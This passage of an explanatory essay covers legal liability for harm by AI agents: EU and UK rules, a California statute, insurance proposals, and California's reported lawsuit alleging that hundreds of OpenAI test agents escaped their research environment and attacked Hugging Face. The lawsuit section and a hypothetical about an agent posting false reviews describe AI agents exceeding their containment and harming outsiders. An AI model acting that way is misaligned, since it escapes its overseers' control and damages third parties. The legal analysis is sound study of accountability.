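### The European Union, California and the United Kingdom

The European Union relies mainly on product liability. Its new Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026, covers products placed on the market after that date. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A court assessing whether a product is defective can consider its ability to keep learning after release, and manufacturers remain responsible for defects that come from their own updates. If technical complexity makes a defect or its effects excessively hard to prove, a court can presume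 them once the claimant shows they are likely.

The directive compensates individuals for death, injury, property damage and the loss of personal data, such as family photographs erased by a defective agent. It wouldn't cover the Munich seller, because a business that loses orders has suffered a purely financial loss.

A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped with cases like the seller's. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's output. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so later that year. Claims based on fault therefore still depend on the national laws of the 27 member states.

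Since January 2026, California law has barred defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from defending themselves by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still raise other defences, including arguments about causation, foreseeability and other people's share of the fault. The law doesn't create a new ground for suing, so a claimant still has to prove negligence, a defective product or some other wrong.

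UK regulators are applying existing law to AI agents. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) brings together the regulators for competition, finance, data protection and communications. On 30 October 2026 it published a joint statement on how current legal frameworks apply to personal AI agents (DRCF, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy*, 2026). On 16 November the four regulators wrote to ministers setting out what they expect of firms that sell such agents (letter released by DRCF, 2026). The financial regulator, the FCA, then published its own expectations in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), addressed to technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms.

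Britain's data-protection regulator has taken a similar position to California's on autonomy. One of its directors, Richard Nevinson, said that an agent's autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance" (quoted in Neely, 2026, *AI agents*). The regulator also acknowledged that current methods of training large models are hard to reconcile with British data-protection law, and opened a call for evidence to inform a statutory code.

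Relying on existing regulators avoids a long wait for legislation, but it doesn't necessarily give a victim someone to sue. Ashurst notes that a single fraud by a payment agent could fall within the powers of all four regulators, and they might have inconsistent expectations. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, argues that essential gaps in liability remain, especially for the developers of AI models. California is now testing how far existing law applies to one of those developers.

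### California v. OpenAI

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the attack on Hugging Face. According to the California Attorney General's complaint, *The People of the State of California v. OpenAI Foundation*, the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents that should have stayed inside OpenAI's research environment. The state alleges that OpenAI tested models without proper monitoring even though it knew they were dangerous, and that it misled the public about its safeguards. The state also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents.

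California Attorney General Rob Bonta told reporters, "I reject the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines", as quoted in *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public* (Wells, 2026). The complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and focuses on what OpenAI did beforehand, so that the state doesn't have to prove any agent's intent. The state also doesn't need to work out which agent did what, because the same company ran them all.

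California relies on two legal theories. Its Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, which could cover misleading statements about safety. Public nuisance law lets the state act against conduct that interferes with rights shared by the community. Courts disagree about how far nuisance law extends. In 2017 a California appeals court upheld nuisance liability for companies that had promoted lead paint, but in 2021 Oklahoma's highest court refused to apply it to an opioid manufacturer. Testing software is very different from promoting lead paint or making opioids, so the nuisance claim may be the harder of the two to win.

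OpenAI replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The company also said that since July it had published a technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified the organisations affected and strengthened its safeguards (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*).

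The first part of this reply could help either side. If no lab can reliably contain its agents, a court might doubt that OpenAI fell below a reasonable standard. But a problem every lab knew about was also foreseeable, and American courts don't let an industry set its own standard of care. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an appeals court held a tugboat owner liable for cargo lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though most other tugs had none. OpenAI's later improvements may persuade a judge that a broad injunction is unnecessary, but they don't show that its earlier precautions were adequate.

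The state wants a court order to change OpenAI's practices, the return of money and profits, and civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants. The total depends on what counts as a violation, the same choice that divided the programmers who coded speed limits. With *N* violations by each defendant, it is

2 × $2,500 × *N* = $5,000 × *N*.

The following totals are hypothetical, and assume that a court finds both defendants responsible for every violation and imposes the full amount.

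| What counts as one violation | Violations by each defendant | Total penalty |
|---|---|---|
| The July attack as a whole | 1 | $5,000 |
| Each loss of control, if there were 80 | 80 | $400,000 |
| Each agent in the July attack, if there were 700 | 700 | $3.5 million |
| Each person misled, if there were a million | 1,000,000 | $5 billion |

Xinhua reports about 700 agents, but counting agents would be a strange way to measure the wrong. The total would fall to $5,000 if one agent did the same damage by working longer, and it would rise if an agent made more copies of itself, even though Hugging Face's loss would be the same. Damages avoid this problem because they depend on the victim's loss.

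In another case, *People v. Hyundai*, the California Attorney General describes penalties as mandatory "for each act of unfair competition", which leaves open what counts as an act. Courts have sometimes counted individual communications. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for each of nearly 242,000 violations. If the court in the OpenAI case counts misleading statements in a similar way, the number of agents may hardly affect the total penalty. The judge can also set a lower amount for each violation after considering how serious and deliberate the conduct was.

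### Whether losing a stake settles the claim

If OpenAI had locked a deposit in a smart contract before testing its agents, and the contract had slashed the deposit after the attack, California could still have sued. A private scheme can't release a company from public law, although a judge might take the lost deposit into account when setting a penalty.

The size of a private claim depends on where the forfeited deposit goes. If the contract pays the Singapore firm's €5,000 deposit to the Munich seller, the firm should owe only the remaining €15,000 of the seller's €20,000 claim, since damages aren't meant to compensate anyone twice. If the contract destroys the deposit, as Ethereum does, the firm still owes the full €20,000 and loses €25,000 in total.

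Members of a scheme can agree among themselves that a deposit is the most anyone will have to pay. Businesses often make similar agreements, and a known maximum makes it easier to buy insurance. But the agreement doesn't limit what outsiders such as the Munich seller can claim. Consumer law also restricts such limits. In Britain, for instance, a business can't use its terms to exclude liability for death or injury caused by its negligence.

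A deposit can be too large as well as too small. English courts won't enforce a contractual penalty that is out of all proportion to the legitimate interest it protects. An owner who loses a $50,000 deposit over a $50 booking might therefore recover the money by suing.

### Whether passing the checks is a defence

An operator whose agent passed every coded check will present the log in court as evidence of reasonable care. In most American states, obeying a safety regulation is evidence of reasonable care but doesn't prove it, because regulations usually set minimum standards. Passing a check written by a private platform should be no stronger evidence than that. If the Singapore firm's software checked reviews for insults but never for false claims, a perfect record would be weak evidence that the firm had been careful.

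The log can also help the other side. A record of 40 blocked attempts to post false reviews would show that the firm knew about the danger before the 41st got through.

Under the EU's new product directive, a manufacturer has a defence if the law required the feature that made the product defective. A manufacturer that could have met the legal requirement with a safer design can't use this defence.

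Reed Smith's *Regulators turn their attention to agentic AI* explains that Britain's Competition and Markets Authority wants traders to have people regularly review how their agents handle prices, marketing, refunds and complaints. If an agent produces unlawful results, the trader must correct it promptly. A trader who relied only on a record of passed checks, or waited for the software to report a failure, would not meet these expectations.

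There is a reasonable case for giving coded checks more legal force. A restaurant owner who uses a booking agent can't audit a language model, and may be unable to afford insurance without knowing what the law requires. But making the checks a complete defence would go too far, because the owner would then have no reason to act on problems they missed. A legislature could instead have courts presume that an operator who passed an approved set of checks was careful, unless the victim proves otherwise. The EU's AI Act already uses a similar presumption for regulatory compliance, treating AI systems built to certain official standards as meeting its corresponding requirements.

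Under a Texas law that took effect in January 2026, a company has a defense against a state enforcement action if it discovered the violation through its own testing. This gives companies a reason to look for faults that their existing checks don't cover.

### Who answers for a wrongly coded rule

A coded rule that is too lenient lets an agent harm someone, and the victim can use the routes already described. A rule that is too strict takes money from an owner whose agent did nothing wrong.

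The owner's best claim is usually against the platform, and it depends on what the platform promised. If the terms allow a $400 penalty for "market manipulation" and the program fines an agent for lawful orders, the platform has broken its contract and should repay the $400, even if its programmers interpreted the law reasonably. But if the terms make the code's decision final, the owner may have agreed to pay whatever penalty the code imposes. A court might still refuse to enforce that term, especially against a consumer.

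The programmers are harder to hold liable. An employed programmer's mistakes are normally the employer's responsibility, and an outside supplier's contract often caps its liability. The EU product directive doesn't cover a wrongly slashed deposit either, because the loss is purely financial. American courts have also been reluctant to hold programmers responsible for what other people do with their code. In 2025 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of federal securities claims against the developers of Uniswap, a cryptocurrency exchange that runs on smart contracts, over fraudulent tokens that others had sold there. That ruling offers less protection to programmers whose own code contains the error.

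A lawyer who certifies that the code matches the law could be liable for professional negligence. This risk gives lawyers a good reason to hesitate, as many did when researchers asked them to certify a Catala program. It also gives the certificate some value to the owner who relies on it.

Some schemes have no company behind them. In 2021, hackers stole about $55 million from users of one of them, bZx. Two years later, a federal judge in California let a negligence claim proceed against people who held tokens with voting rights, because the users plausibly alleged that these holders were partners in a business. Each member of a general partnership can be liable for all of its debts. People who vote on the benchmarks in a registry like ETHOS could face the same argument if they approve a careless rule. Chaffer and colleagues propose giving AI agents their own legal entities with limited liability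 and compulsory insurance, but the people who write the benchmarks need protection too.

When a government applies the wrong rule, the public usually pays. Australian taxpayers, not the officials who designed the scheme, funded the Robodebt refunds and compensation. Public funding compensates the victims but gives the people responsible less reason to be careful.

### Insurance or built-in duties

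Supporters of liability argue that if lawmakers make the right company pay for the harm an AI agent causes, the company will look for the cheapest way to prevent it, so lawmakers don't need to know how to make the agent safe. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by the legal scholar Gabriel Weil, goes further and argues for strict liability for some of the harm from advanced AI and for compulsory insurance.

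Insurance can replace a rare, uncertain loss with a regular premium that falls when the deployer takes precautions. Suppose an agent has a 2% chance each year of causing a $1 million loss, and monitoring would reduce this to 0.5%. Ignoring the insurer's costs and profit, monitoring would cut the annual premium from $20,000 to $5,000. A deployer who can buy monitoring for $8,000 a year will do so, even if no one has written a definition of harm into code.

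This works only if insurers can estimate the risk and check that the monitoring takes place. They have little experience with AI agents, and a model update can make last year's claims a poor guide to future ones. Some would rather avoid the risk. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy terms for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm from generative AI.

Very large harms cause a deeper problem because no company can pay for them. Suppose a developer with $5 billion in assets runs a test that has a one in 1,000 chance of causing $100 billion in damage. The expected harm is $100 million, but the developer can lose at most $5 billion, so its own expected loss is only $5 million. It has no financial reason to spend $20 million on a precaution that would remove the danger, even though the precaution would prevent five times that much expected harm.

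Weil proposes awarding punitive damages in smaller cases that could easily have been much worse. If an incident causes $1 million in harm, and the same failure had a one in 10,000 chance of causing $100 billion, a court would add $10 million. The company would then pay for the risk while it can still afford to. But the probability is hard to estimate. If it was actually one in a million, the court should add only $100,000, and it has little evidence for choosing between the two figures.

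O'Keefe and colleagues propose building legal duties into the agent so that it refuses to cause harm. This suits cases where money can't repair the damage or where nobody will be able to pay, such as fraud by an agent whose anonymous deployer has disappeared. It can also stop an agent from helping a user who doesn't care about being sued. But training can't yet guarantee that an agent will obey, and when it doesn't, victims still need another source of compensation.

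Arbel and colleagues combine the two approaches by making agents lose resources they need for their own goals. That would give even an agent with no respect for the law a reason to obey it. This approach would not help much with a $100 billion disaster, because an A-corp can run out of money just as the developer can.

Liability and insurance should be the main way to deal with a loss like the Munich seller's. The firm can afford €20,000, could have prevented the reviews, and knows more than any legislator about how to prevent others. Duties built into the agent matter more as the possible harm grows beyond what anyone can pay, or as the people responsible become harder to find. Even then, a developer has a stronger reason to build these duties in properly if it can be sued for leaving them out.
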